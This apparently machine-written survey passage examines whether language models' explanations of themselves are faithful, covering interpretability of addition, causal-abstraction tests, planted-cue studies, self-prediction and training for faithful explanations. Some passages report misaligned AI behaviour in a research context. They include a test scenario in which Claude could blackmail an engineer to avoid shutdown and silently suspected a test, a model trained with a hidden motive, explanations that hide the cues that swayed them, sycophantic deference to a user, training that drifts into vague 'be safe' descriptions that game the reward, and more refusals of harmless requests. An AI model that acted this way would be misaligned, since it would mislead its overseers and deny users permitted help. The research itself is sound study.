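Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their addition experiments support the claim that Claude uses the two paths, but they don't rule out a carry in the part of the computation that the features miss.

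### Clocks and circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) describe addition quite differently in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, a study of GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They found that these models represent a number as a point on a helix, which combines a straight line for the number's size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. The models then add by rotating around the circles, like the hands of a clock.

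On the circle of 10, each unit is 36 degrees. The number 36 is 6 units past a full turn, at 216 degrees, and 59 is 9 units past one, at 324 degrees. The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5. On the circle of 100, each unit is 3.6 degrees, so 36 is at 129.6 degrees and 59 is at 212.4 degrees. These add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95.

The circle of 100 would be enough if the model could read it precisely. But 94, 95 and 96 are very close together on it, so the smaller circles may help the model tell them apart.

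To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in an addition problem, then inserted the original number's position on the helix. This raised the original answer's score by 7.21 points, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the full activations, so the helix carries most of the information that the model uses to add. Inserting the helix position worked less well when the task was to multiply by 1.5 (5.16 points, compared with 7.86), so the helix probably doesn't capture everything the model represents about numbers.

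In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B also uses circles to answer questions like "What month is six months after August?" It converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. Just 28 neurons in one layer do much of the adding. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 percent, while switching off all the other neurons of the same type in that layer cut it only to 86 percent.

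The researchers could also change the model's answer by moving its internal representation around the circles, but they had to make the circles many times larger than normal. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by Goodfire, the company behind the study, therefore calls the account compelling but incomplete.

Other papers give different accounts of how models do arithmetic. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes separate circuits for each digit, so that changing the circuit for the units changes only the units. However, its main experiments used sums without carries. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes four stages in Llama-3-8B, but its methods show only what information is present, not whether the model uses it. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) found that small models trained on arithmetic do compute a carry for each digit, so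 "I carried the one" would be a reasonable description of how those models add.

### Whether there is one true description

Some of these accounts can be true together because they describe the same process at different levels of detail. A feature for "6 + 9 ends in 5" and a rotation on the circle of 10 both give the last digit of the sum. The straight line and the circle of 100 could provide its rough size. Ameisen and colleagues see their account as essentially a high-precision and a low-precision version of the clock. But some of their features respond to properties the circles don't describe, such as a sum starting with 9. The studies also looked at different models, which may add in different ways.

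A less detailed account still has to predict what happens when something inside the model changes. The two-path account predicts that changing the last-digit path won't change the rough size. The school method predicts that some part of the model holds a carry, and that changing that carry from 1 to 0 will lower the tens digit by one without changing the last digit. Because these predictions differ, the school method isn't just a simpler description of the two paths.

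### Swapping a carry between two sums

Researchers call the precise version of this idea *causal abstraction*. A tester writes the stated procedure as a small program and matches each intermediate value in it, such as the carry, to a part of the model. The tester then runs the model on two inputs and copies that part's activations from the second run into the first. If the match is right, the model's answer should change in the same way as the program's answer does when the matching value is swapped.

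Let *N*(*x*, *x*′) be the model's answer to *x* with the part copied from *x*′, and *A*(*x*, *x*′) the program's answer to *x* with the matching value copied from *x*′. The *interchange intervention accuracy*, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines formally, is the share of input pairs for which

*N*(*x*, *x*′) = *A*(*x*, *x*′).

Copying activations from a real run ensures that the part only takes values it would have for some input, as Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) explain in *MIB*. Adding noise or setting activations to zero can instead put the model in a state that never occurs naturally.

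Take 36 + 59 = 95, which has a carry, and 12 + 41 = 53, which doesn't. Copying the carry from the second sum into the first replaces a 1 with a 0. The tens digit becomes 3 + 5 + 0 = 8, so the model should answer 85. Other results would suggest that the copied part holds something else:

| What the copied part holds | Predicted answer to 36 + 59 |
|---|---|
| The carry | 85 |
| The last digit of the sum | 93 |
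| The tens digit of the sum | 55 |
| The rough size of the sum | Probably 55 |
| The whole sum | 53 |
| Nothing that affects the answer | 95 |

The choice of the second sum matters because some sums wouldn't show whether the carry or the tens digit had been copied. With 32 + 51 = 83, for example, copying either one would give 85. The swap should also work in reverse, so copying the carry from 36 + 59 into 12 + 41 should give 63.

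A single success could be luck, so a tester needs many pairs. When Dalton tried to swap carries in Olmo, the model rarely gave the predicted answer.

Feucht and colleagues had much more success with months. In one example, they copied the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April", which should change the answer from June to December. Copying the starting month this way worked more than 95 percent of the time. They also copied the result of a question about months into an ordinary sum. Copying the result of "six months after August", for example, should make the model answer 14. This gave the expected number, or that number plus 100, more than 60 percent of the time.

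Suppose Llama explained its answer by saying, "August is month 8, and 8 + 6 = 14, which is February." These experiments would support the claim that it added 8 and 6. The researchers didn't study how the model gets from 14 to February, so a claim to have subtracted 12 would remain untested. If Llama claimed to have counted through the months one by one, the experiments would be evidence against that claim.

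Swaps can also show where a mistake happens. Llama gave the wrong month for some questions, such as which month is twenty months after October. Swaps showed that in 63 percent of these cases it had still computed the right sum and made the error later, when it converted the sum to a month.

The hardest step is finding the right part of the model to swap. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a method that learns which combination of activations to use. On one small network, it found a match with 100 percent accuracy. But a method that can choose from many combinations may find one that produces the right answers for the wrong reason. A tester should therefore use new pairs for the final test and check whether a false procedure can score as well. A low score may mean that the procedure is wrong or that the tester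 swapped the wrong part.

### Whether the explanation uses the cause of the answer

Causal abstraction tests the steps that lead to an answer. Researchers can also test whether the model uses information about those steps when it explains itself. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) did this with a planted cue, a sentence saying that a domain expert had concluded that a particular wrong option was correct.

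| Model | Increase in the suggested wrong answer | Explanations crediting the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% |

A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, was less affected, with an increase of 29.7 points. In all the models except Qwen3-8B, explanations credited the expert in at most 1.8 percent of cases. Explanations were limited to 48 tokens, and the limit cut off a few just before they would have mentioned the expert, but too few to change the result.

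When an explanation doesn't mention the expert, the cue may not have affected the explanation, or may have influenced it without being mentioned. To find out which, Eftekharizadeh looked for three kinds of evidence inside the models and paired each with a control.

**One hypothesis was that a few components account for most of the cue's effect.** If so, the explanation might depend on those components to use the cue. Some components matter for almost any text, so the test compared the strongest components with a random set of the same type from the same layers. The strongest components had 1.85 times the effect of the random ones, below the required ratio of 2.

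Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the run in which the model answered into the run in which it explained its answer. This shifted the model's predictions for the explanation by 0.194 on the study's scale. But copying activations from a run in which the expert had recommended a different option shifted them by 0.189, so nearly all of the effect came from inserting activations at all, regardless of which option the expert had named.

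A simple statistical model could use the activations to recover which option the expert named, accounting for 94 to 97 percent of the variation. To test whether the explanation used this information, Eftekharizadeh erased it from the activations at the end of the question. In Llama-3.2-3B, this moved the predictions only 0.28 percent as far as naming a different option in the prompt would have. The effect was still larger than that of erasing a random direction with similar statistical properties.

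A stricter control showed that even this effect was mostly unrelated to the cue. Eftekharizadeh refitted the statistical model after scrambling the labels for which option the expert had named. Erasing the resulting direction, which should contain no information about the cue, produced 61 to 76 percent of the same effect, above the limit of 50 percent set in advance. Erasing the real direction had no measurable effect in Qwen3-1.7B and negligible effects in Qwen3-8B.

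Llama-3.2-1B did pass one version of the test, in which Eftekharizadeh replaced the information instead of erasing it. But the replacement changed the activations about three times as much as one control did and twelve times as much as the other, which may be why it had a larger effect. The model also had to explain the same answer every time, so changing the option the expert named changed whether the expert agreed with that answer. The explanation might have changed because of the disagreement.

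The cue may still have affected the explanations despite these failures, because each test covered only one way the cue might affect the explanation, at one place in the model and with one strength of intervention. The third test, for example, erased information at a single token. The expert's sentence was still in the prompt, so the model could have read it again while writing the explanation. A failed test can show at most that the use of the cue is "not established".

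Even a clear pass would not show that the explanation was accurate, because a model can use information about a cause without mentioning it.

### Translating activations into words

Another approach is to get a second account of what the model is doing and compare it with the model's own. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that turns activations into text using two modified copies of the model under study. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original.

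The descriptions sometimes include things the model doesn't mention. In one simulated scenario, Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. It chose not to, and wrote nothing about suspecting a test. But the tool's description of its activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." Descriptions suggested that Claude suspected a test on 26 percent of problems in a well-known coding benchmark, compared with less than 1 percent of real conversations. This difference shows that the tool doesn't produce such descriptions for every input, but not whether the suspicion affected what Claude did.

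Anthropic also tested whether the tool could help auditors uncover a hidden motive. Researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a single motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Without access to the data used to train this motive, auditors identified it 12 to 15 percent of the time with the tool and less than 3 percent without it.

The descriptions can be wrong. One cited the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" as part of the text, but it was not there. Anyone can catch an error like this by reading the text, but a false claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to check. Training rewards descriptions that help with reconstruction, and a false detail might help if it conveys the right topic. Anthropic therefore looks for themes across descriptions rather than relying on single claims, and tries to confirm those themes with other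 methods.

A description can also be accurate about information that the model doesn't use, which may be one reason such descriptions didn't help predictors in Karvonen and colleagues' tests.

Agreement between the tool and the model's own explanation is only weak evidence that both are right. The tool is built from copies of the same model, so it may have learned the same common-sense ideas about how people solve problems. If the tool described Claude as carrying the one in 36 + 59, it might be repeating the method taught in school. Disagreement is more useful because it gives researchers something to test. For example, if the tool's description mentioned a sum in the low nineties, a tester would have reason to look for a rough estimate inside the model and swap it with one from another addition problem.

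## Whether models can report on themselves, and what training changes

Interpretability tools describe a model from the outside, but approximability, the third condition for process consistency, requires the model itself to describe its procedure accurately. The model could do this from information about its own workings or by guessing well from general knowledge. Either would satisfy the condition, but a guess is likely to fail when the real cause is surprising, which is when people most need an explanation.

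### The argument that models cannot explain themselves

In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar argues that a model's explanation of its output is just more output. It can't reflect the weights, training data or activations behind the answer unless the model can access that information while it writes. Asking for the answer and the explanation in one prompt may change the answer, but it gives the explanation no better basis.

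Sarkar gives the example of New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and got the reply that it was, and that legal databases contained it. ChatGPT produced this reply in the same way as the citation, so the reply was not evidence that the case existed.

The way models are trained strengthens the argument. A model's training text can't describe its activations, because the model didn't exist when the text was written, and people who rate its explanations usually can't see its activations. So even a model that could use information about its own computation may never have been trained to put it into words. Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it carried the one fits this account.

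A transformer has some access to its earlier computation in principle, so the premise that the information is out of reach is the weak point. The same weights produce the answer and the explanation, so the model can work through the question again. If the explanation comes in the same conversation, the model can also attend to its activations on the question, which are the ones that led to the answer because adding text at the end doesn't change them. Experiments are needed to show whether the model uses that access, and Eftekharizadeh's tests with a planted cue could not establish that it did.

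### Predicting one's own answers

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) reported early evidence that models have such access. The researchers asked models to predict, without any written reasoning, how they would respond to hypothetical prompts. For example, they might ask a model what the second character of its response would be if it had to complete "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would write "Fuji" should answer "u". The researchers then checked the prediction by giving the model the actual prompt in a separate session.

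To test whether another model could predict a model's behavior as well as the model itself could, researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B on about 30,000 examples of its own behavior and trained GPT-4o to predict Llama from the same number of examples. They also did the reverse, then tested both models on new kinds of prompts.

| Model whose answers they predicted | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the other model |
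|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Each model predicted its own behavior better, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More examples wouldn't have closed the gap either, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama leveled off at about 35 percent after 10,000 examples.

In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training changed GPT-4o's behavior but included no questions about that behavior. On prompts where its answers had changed, GPT-4o's predictions of its own behavior matched the new behavior 35.4 percent of the time and the old behavior 21.7 percent of the time.

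Binder and colleagues suggest that the models use *self-simulation*, which means working out the answer internally and then reporting something about it. This would explain why the models failed to predict features of long outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write.

The result is also limited as evidence about explanations, because a model that can tell it would write "Fuji" may not know why it would, and anyone can find out what it would write by running the prompt. The model's advantage in predicting itself disappeared on a question closer to explanation, whether it would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5 percent of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5 percent of the time.

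### Reporting learned preferences

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models can report what drives their choices. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, and gave each one random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes. If *wᵢ* is the weight on attribute *i* and *oᵢ* is an option's value on that attribute, the decision-maker picks the option with the higher total

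Σ *wᵢoᵢ*.

For example, if Macbeth's weights were 80 for natural light and −40 for ceiling height, he would like bright condos with low ceilings. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, without showing the models the weights. They then estimated the weights each model used from its new choices and asked it, in separate sessions, to report them. The table shows the correlation between the reported and estimated weights.

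| Model giving the reports | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, which hadn't seen the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model trained on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Same model after practice reporting other decision-makers' weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The weights were random, so the models couldn't have guessed them from common sense, and they couldn't infer them by rereading their choices, which weren't in the same session. They had learned a rule from examples and could partly state it, unlike the GPT-3 models that Sherburn and colleagues tested. The reports were still rough. At a correlation of 0.54, they accounted for about 29 percent of the variation in the weights, and at 0.74, about 55 percent.

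Practice also helped the models report preferences that the researchers hadn't trained into them, such as which of two cereals Jean Valjean would prefer. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Common sense could explain some of this accuracy, because anyone who knows *Les Misérables* might guess similar weights. The experiment didn't compare the reports with an outsider's guesses, a comparison that Nisbett and Wilson's stricter test of self-knowledge would require.

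Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models were introspecting. Training on Macbeth's choices may have taught a model both to choose bright condos for him and to describe him as someone who likes them. The report would then be accurate without drawing on the computation behind the choice.

### When a similar model does just as well

A model may predict its own behavior better than another model does simply because the other model behaves very differently. GPT-4o behaves differently from Llama, and a model more similar to Llama might have predicted Llama's behavior as well as Llama did.

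Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, designed a test that accounts for similarity between models. They compared 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers training started from. They gave each model pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measured how much more probable one sentence was than the other under that model. They also asked the model directly, for example, which sentence was better English. If a model has special access to its own probabilities, its answers should match those probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a near-copy.

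They found no such advantage. The models usually identified the grammatical sentence by either method, but the correlation between their answers and their own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A model's answers matched the probabilities of its near-copies about as well as they matched its own. The result was the same when models chose the next word of a text, even in nonsense texts with no right answer.

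These models had no training in reporting on themselves. A model can also answer a question about grammar from what it learned about grammar, without drawing on its own probabilities. The result is therefore good evidence that these models didn't report their probabilities when asked such questions, but it doesn't show that they couldn't learn to.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, argue that a self-report should count as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same or less computation. Otherwise, a patient who reads a thermometer would be introspecting about having a fever. They asked four models to write a sentence and then judge whether their sampling temperature was high or low. This setting controls how randomly the software picks each token. Whatever the setting, the models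 nearly always answered "high" after writing a "crazy" sentence and "low" after a factual one. They were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's.

This example illustrates the definition well, but it is a weak test of whether a model can access its own activations. The software applies the temperature after the model has computed its probabilities, so the only trace of it is in the text already written, which an outsider can also read.

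### Training models to describe their internal computation

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to answer three kinds of question:

- What kind of text activates a given feature?
- How would the answer change if researchers replaced some activations with those from another input?
- How would the answer change without a hint in the prompt?

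The first two concern the internal computation, and the third the decision rule. The researchers found the correct answers with interpretability tools and experiments, then used them as training data. For example, they had a model complete "Paris is the capital of" with some activations copied from "Rome is the capital of". If this changed the answer to "Italy", they trained the model to predict that change.

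The table shows how often two models gave a completely correct answer about Qwen3-8B.

| Model giving the explanation | Replaced activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |

Without training, Qwen could hardly describe itself, and it predicted that removing the hint would change its answer only 8.6 percent of the time. Training mattered much more than whether the model was describing itself, but Qwen still had a clear advantage over Llama, especially on hints.

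In Karvonen and colleagues' study, by contrast, Llama 3.1 8B learned to predict Qwen3-8B's behavior as well as Qwen did. The tasks may explain the difference. Once the hint is removed, Qwen is left with a multiple-choice question and may be able to work out the one-letter answer internally. The behaviors Karvonen and colleagues studied mostly appeared in longer replies, which are harder to simulate. But Binder and colleagues found that a model had no advantage over other models in predicting whether it would give in to a follow-up question, so short answers can't be the whole explanation.

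For features, similarity could explain the entire advantage. The next table shows how well various models described the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. The first column is a judge's rating, out of 100, of descriptions of new features. The second is the correlation, multiplied by 100, between a complete activation's real pattern across a text and the pattern its description implies.

| Model giving the description | Features | Complete activations |
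|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B with prior alignment | 74.1 | 33.8 |

Llama-3-8B, an earlier version, described Llama-3.1-8B as well as that model described itself. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B did worse, partly because its activations have a different format. When the researchers first trained a step to translate Llama-3.1-8B's activations into the larger model's format, the gap shrank by 83 percent on features and 57 percent on complete activations. The advantage seems to come from having similar activations rather than from being the same model.

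The comparisons on replaced activations and hints tested Qwen only against a model from another family. Similarity might therefore explain all of Qwen's advantage there or none of it. Finding out would require testing a near-copy of Qwen.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the overall evidence on privileged access mixed. Approximability doesn't depend on whether models have such access, because a model that describes its procedure accurately satisfies the condition even if a closely related model could also describe it accurately. The question does matter to developers, because if a related model does just as well, they can train a separate copy to give the explanations and leave the original unchanged.

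### Training the explanation or the behavior

*Self-CTRL* uses reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely. The reward is a score φ(*d*, *y*) for how well the model's description *d* of how it handles a type of request predicts its response *y* to such a request. Training tries to maximize the average score,

E[φ(*d*, *y*)].

Developers can raise this average in two ways, which they can also combine. *Explanation training* changes the model's descriptions to fit its responses, and *behavior training* does the reverse. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote that it wouldn't respond to requests that invoke stereotypes or discrimination, but then produced an argument for ignoring non-Western thinkers. Explanation training would make the stated rule less strict, while behavior training would make the model refuse.

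The first experiment used imaginary coins, so that the correct description of each was a single number. A model learned to generate flips for 100 named coins, each with its own chance of landing heads. It also learned to state that chance for half of the coins, but saw only flips for the other 50. The researchers then used explanation training on 40 of those 50 and held out the other ten.

The reward was the log-likelihood of the model's own flips given the chance it had stated. Suppose it generates seven heads in ten flips. If it states a chance *p*, its reward is

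7 log *p* + 3 log(1 − *p*),

which is −6.1 for *p* = 0.7, −6.9 for *p* = 0.5 and −7.6 for *p* = 0.9, using natural logarithms. The best strategy is to state the chance that matches its own flips, and nobody has to tell the model the right number.

The researchers measured accuracy with R², which is 1 if the stated chances match the flips perfectly and 0 if they do no better than stating the average for every coin. R² rose from −0.23 to 0.65 on the 40 coins and from 0.24 to 0.64 on the ten held-out coins. A model that had learned the true chances of the 40 coins directly scored about the same on the held-out coins (0.62). Ten coins are a small sample, but the result suggests that the model got better at reporting what it had learned rather than just memorizing 40 numbers.

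In the second experiment, Llama described its policy for refusing requests. Another model, Gemini, read the description and wrote some requests that it predicted Llama would refuse and others that it predicted Llama would answer. Gemini also predicted Llama's behavior on a separate set of 400 requests, with and without the description. Comparing these two sets of predictions gives the normalized simulatability gain (NSG).

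| Training | Expected refusals that Llama did refuse | NSG |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | −0.09 |
| Explanation | 92% | 0.81 |
| Both | 91% | 0.66 |
| Behavior | 62% | −0.29 |

Before training, Llama was much more permissive than its description implied. Explanation training mostly fixed this, and Llama still answered 99 percent of the requests that Gemini predicted it would answer.

Behavior training made Llama safer. The success rate of harmful requests in a standard test fell from 15 to 0.5 percent, although refusals of harmless requests rose from 1 to 10 percent. But the descriptions became worse guides to Llama's behavior, with an NSG of −0.29. They were still vague, and the training rewarded responses that fit a jury of Llama models' interpretation of them, which could differ from Gemini's.

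Even when behavior training works, it makes the explanation true by changing the rule the model follows. The lending model, for example, decides by postcode, but its explanations cite income. Explanation training would teach it to cite postcode, while behavior training would teach it to decide by income. Changing the rule may be much better for future applicants, but it doesn't make the earlier explanations true, and anyone auditing the earlier decisions needs the model as it was before the training.

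### Rewarding models for naming real influences

Under Cheah and colleagues' reward for matching mentions to influence, an explanation scores 1 if it mentions an inserted word or opinion that changed the answer, or leaves out one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. The inserted text changed the answer in half of the training cases, so a model that always or never mentioned it would get only half the possible reward.

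In a simpler approach, the study also trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between these yes-or-no answers and the word's actual influence rose from −0.01 to 0.54. But when asked to explain an answer, the model often still wrote that the word hadn't affected its decision.

Rewarding the explanations led the models to disclose what had influenced their answers. For inserted words, the correlation (phi) between whether a model mentioned them and whether they influenced its answer reached 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. For user opinions, Cheah and colleagues report the same scores for both kinds of training, 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen, so one pair may be a mistake.

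The explanations also became shorter, especially when they didn't mention the inserted text, which lowers the risk of a false mention but gives readers less information. The influence labels came from the models before training, and the researchers didn't measure how much the models' decisions changed afterwards, so some labels may have become wrong.

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained the reasoning that models write before they answer. A second model reads this reasoning and predicts the first model's answer to a changed question, such as the same question with a cue removed. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's influence, and training favors the new version over the old one.

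In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat a donut that her husband was saving, and the user adds that they think it wasn't. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered no, but it answered yes when the prompt left out the user's opinion. Before training, the model reasoned that the offense was minor. After training, it argued that eating the donut was unacceptable and then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

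The observer's score on cues is

√(share of real influences detected × share of non-influences correctly ruled out).

On a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the share of influences detected rose from 12 to 87 percent, with false alarms below 3 percent. At a false-alarm rate of 3 percent, the score would rise from 34 to 92. Training typically added about 35 points on cues but only about 2 points to the observer's accuracy on general related questions, such as the same question asked about different things.

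The two figures use different measures, but there are good reasons for the large gap between them. Models rarely mentioned the cues before training, and adding one sentence was enough to fix that. General questions have no simple fix like this, and the models could successfully rewrite their reasoning for only 70 to 80 percent of them. On two of the four datasets, the gain on general questions came from more predictable answers rather than better reasoning.

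Because this reasoning comes before the answer, training can also change how the model reaches that answer. The answers probably changed little, since an observer who saw only them predicted about as well before and after training on cues. But in the donut case, a model that used to produce reasoning in support of the user's view now reaches the opposite view and then defers to the user. The decision rule may be the same while the steps are different, so the new account could describe the new steps accurately without showing what the old ones were.

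### Whether training improves more than the test

Any reward based on a test can also encourage outputs that pass the test without being useful. In early versions of Self-CTRL, models often ended up reporting the principle "be safe" for every kind of request. Almost any response fits that rule, so it scored well despite being uninformative. The researchers reduced the problem by asking for specific conditions and using judges with opposing ethical views, who would tend to disagree about a vague rule. The training data also has to include both requests the rule applies to and requests it doesn't. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused so few requests that a vague description could score as well as a precise one.

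Improvements usually carry over to new examples of the same kind. Hase and Potts trained gpt-oss-20b on exam questions with cues, and its score rose by 28 to 47 points on three other datasets. Training also helped with cues the models hadn't seen.

The effects of training carry over less well to new kinds of influence. Llama trained on inserted words reached a phi of only 0.18 on user opinions, Qwen showed no transfer, and training on opinions didn't help either model with inserted words. Hase and Potts also tried cues that argue against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. Training on cues raised Qwen3-235B's score from 34 to 72 on cues that favor an answer, but only from 53 to 57 on cues that argue against one. Hase and Potts also found no transfer between cues and general questions.

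*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) found more encouraging results across styles of explanation. The researchers used feature attribution to find the most influential word in each input, then trained models to either name that word, blank it out or replace it so that the answer would change. For "I hate waking up early", which the model calls negative, the word would be "hate". An explanation passed the test if the corresponding edit changed the model's answer in a new session.

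For Tulu-2 13B on social media posts, the pass rate rose from 14 to 26 percent for naming the word, from 11 to 20 percent for blanking it out and from 30 to 60 percent for replacing it. These rates are low partly because no single word can change the answer in many cases. The training examples for naming the word passed only about 30 percent of the time.

A model trained only to name influential words also got better at blanking them out and replacing them, although these tasks require different kinds of output. Transfer to new subjects was less reliable. Training on posts to name the influential word raised the pass rate by 7 points on questions about whether one sentence follows from another and by 4 points on news topics, but blanking out and replacing words didn't consistently improve on new subjects.

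Doi and colleagues checked whether the model had only learned a list of words that tend to pass the test. The model chose words like "hate" and "love" for posts but "Iraq" and "Google" for news, which is evidence against a fixed list. But an outsider would probably choose those words too, so the model may have become better at guessing which words usually matter rather than at reporting its own decisions.

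Developers who train a model on one kind of test should therefore evaluate it with another, as Karvonen and colleagues did with planted cues. A developer who trains on planted cues, for example, could evaluate the model by changing concepts already in the question. Developers should also check whether another model's explanations would have done as well.

Most of these methods reward descriptions of the decision rule and can't correct a false account of the steps. If the reward is based on answers, a model that adds correctly gets the same reward whether or not it falsely claims that it carried the one. Correcting such an explanation would require training data about the model's internal computation, such as the effects of replacing activations, which Li and colleagues used.

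## A full check worked through with numbers

Suppose a lender uses a language model to approve or decline loan applications. The example and its results are invented, though some of the problems have real counterparts. Each application lists a person's income, debt payments, savings, years in their job and postcode. The model declines an applicant who earns $5,000 a month and pays $1,900 a month toward debts. When a tester asks why, it answers that debt payments already take up 38 percent of her income and that this is too much for another loan.

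### Repeating and rewording the question

The tester first submits the application 30 times in new sessions without asking for an explanation, and the model declines it 29 times. The 95 percent interval for its decline rate runs from 83 to almost 100 percent. With fewer runs, the tester could easily miss instability. If a model gives a different answer 10 percent of the time, the chance of missing this is 59 percent with 5 runs and 12 percent with 20. It takes 29 runs to bring that chance below 5 percent.

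Next, the tester words the request in ten ways and runs each version ten times. The model declines 98 times out of 100, and at least nine times under every wording. The tester counts declines for each wording because the same overall rate can arise in different ways. If the model declined 80 percent of the time, it might be declining about eight times out of ten under every wording, which would mean that its decisions are partly random. Or it might always decline under eight wordings and never under the other two, which would mean that the wording matters.

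These 100 answers all concern one application, so they reveal little about others. For the same reason, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats all the paraphrases of a question as one unit when estimating uncertainty. The tester runs 200 more applications ten times each and finds that the model gives its usual decision 97 percent of the time, so simulability seems to hold.

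Repeated runs also make averages more precise, but with diminishing returns. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through a case in which a model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent across questions. Running each question *K* times multiplies the variance of the average by

(1 + 2/*K*) / 3.

Running each application twice cuts the variance by a third and running it four times cuts it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. Repeating runs helps when applications are scarce, but adding new applications is better when they are easy to get, since 2,000 applications run once give half the variance of 500 applications run four times. Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that when researchers compare two models on the same questions, random variation in the answers typically adds more noise than the choice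 of questions.

Lowering the model's temperature would make its decisions more repeatable, but Miller advises against this because it changes the model under test. A model that approves an application in 51 percent of runs might approve it every time at temperature zero, which would hide how close the decision was.

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that both kinds of variation undermine existing tests of faithfulness. Many of these tests assume that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar, but even removing a comma can change the result. So if a tester changes a postcode and the decision changes, the postcode may have had nothing to do with the change.

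They conclude that existing methods are unsuitable for self-explanations. That conclusion seems too strong if the tester measures the variation and includes control edits. Wording also doesn't always matter much. When *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tried three versions of its prompts on Qwen3-32B, the normalized gains were 0.27, 0.30 and 0.26, with overlapping intervals.

### Whether the explanation fits

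The tester collects explanations for 200 decisions, removes any sentence that states the decision, and asks a judge to infer it. The judge is right 192 times. When another model rewrites the explanations to support the opposite decision, the judge infers the original decision only five times, so the judge is relying on the explanations.

The tester also compares the explanations with the applications and finds no invented facts. This simple check can catch serious errors. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) had four small open models assess real mortgage applications and choose reasons from a standard list for each denial. The prompts contained no information about credit history, yet one model, trained for finance, cited it in about half of its denials for majority-Black neighborhoods in Georgia.

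So far, the tester knows only that the loan model's explanations fit its answers.

### Predicting 500 other decisions

The tester now has a predictor judge 500 pairs of similar applications, with and without the explanations.

| | Right with explanation | Wrong with explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without explanation | 330 | 30 | 360 |
| Wrong without explanation | 75 | 65 | 140 |
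| Total | 405 | 95 | 500 |

The explanation corrects 15 percent of the predictions and spoils 6 percent, so accuracy rises by 9 points, from 72 to 81 percent. To calculate the uncertainty, score each pair 1 if the explanation corrects the prediction, −1 if it spoils it and 0 otherwise. Then

mean = 0.15 − 0.06 = 0.09,

variance = 0.15 + 0.06 − 0.09² = 0.2019,

standard error = √(0.2019 / 500) = 0.020,

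95% interval = 0.09 ± 1.96 × 0.020, or about 0.05 to 0.13.

The gain is therefore probably between 5 and 13 points. The normalized gain is 9/28, or 0.32. Treating the two accuracies as if they came from separate sets of applications would ignore that the predictor judged the same pairs both times, and would give a wider interval, from 4 to 14 points.

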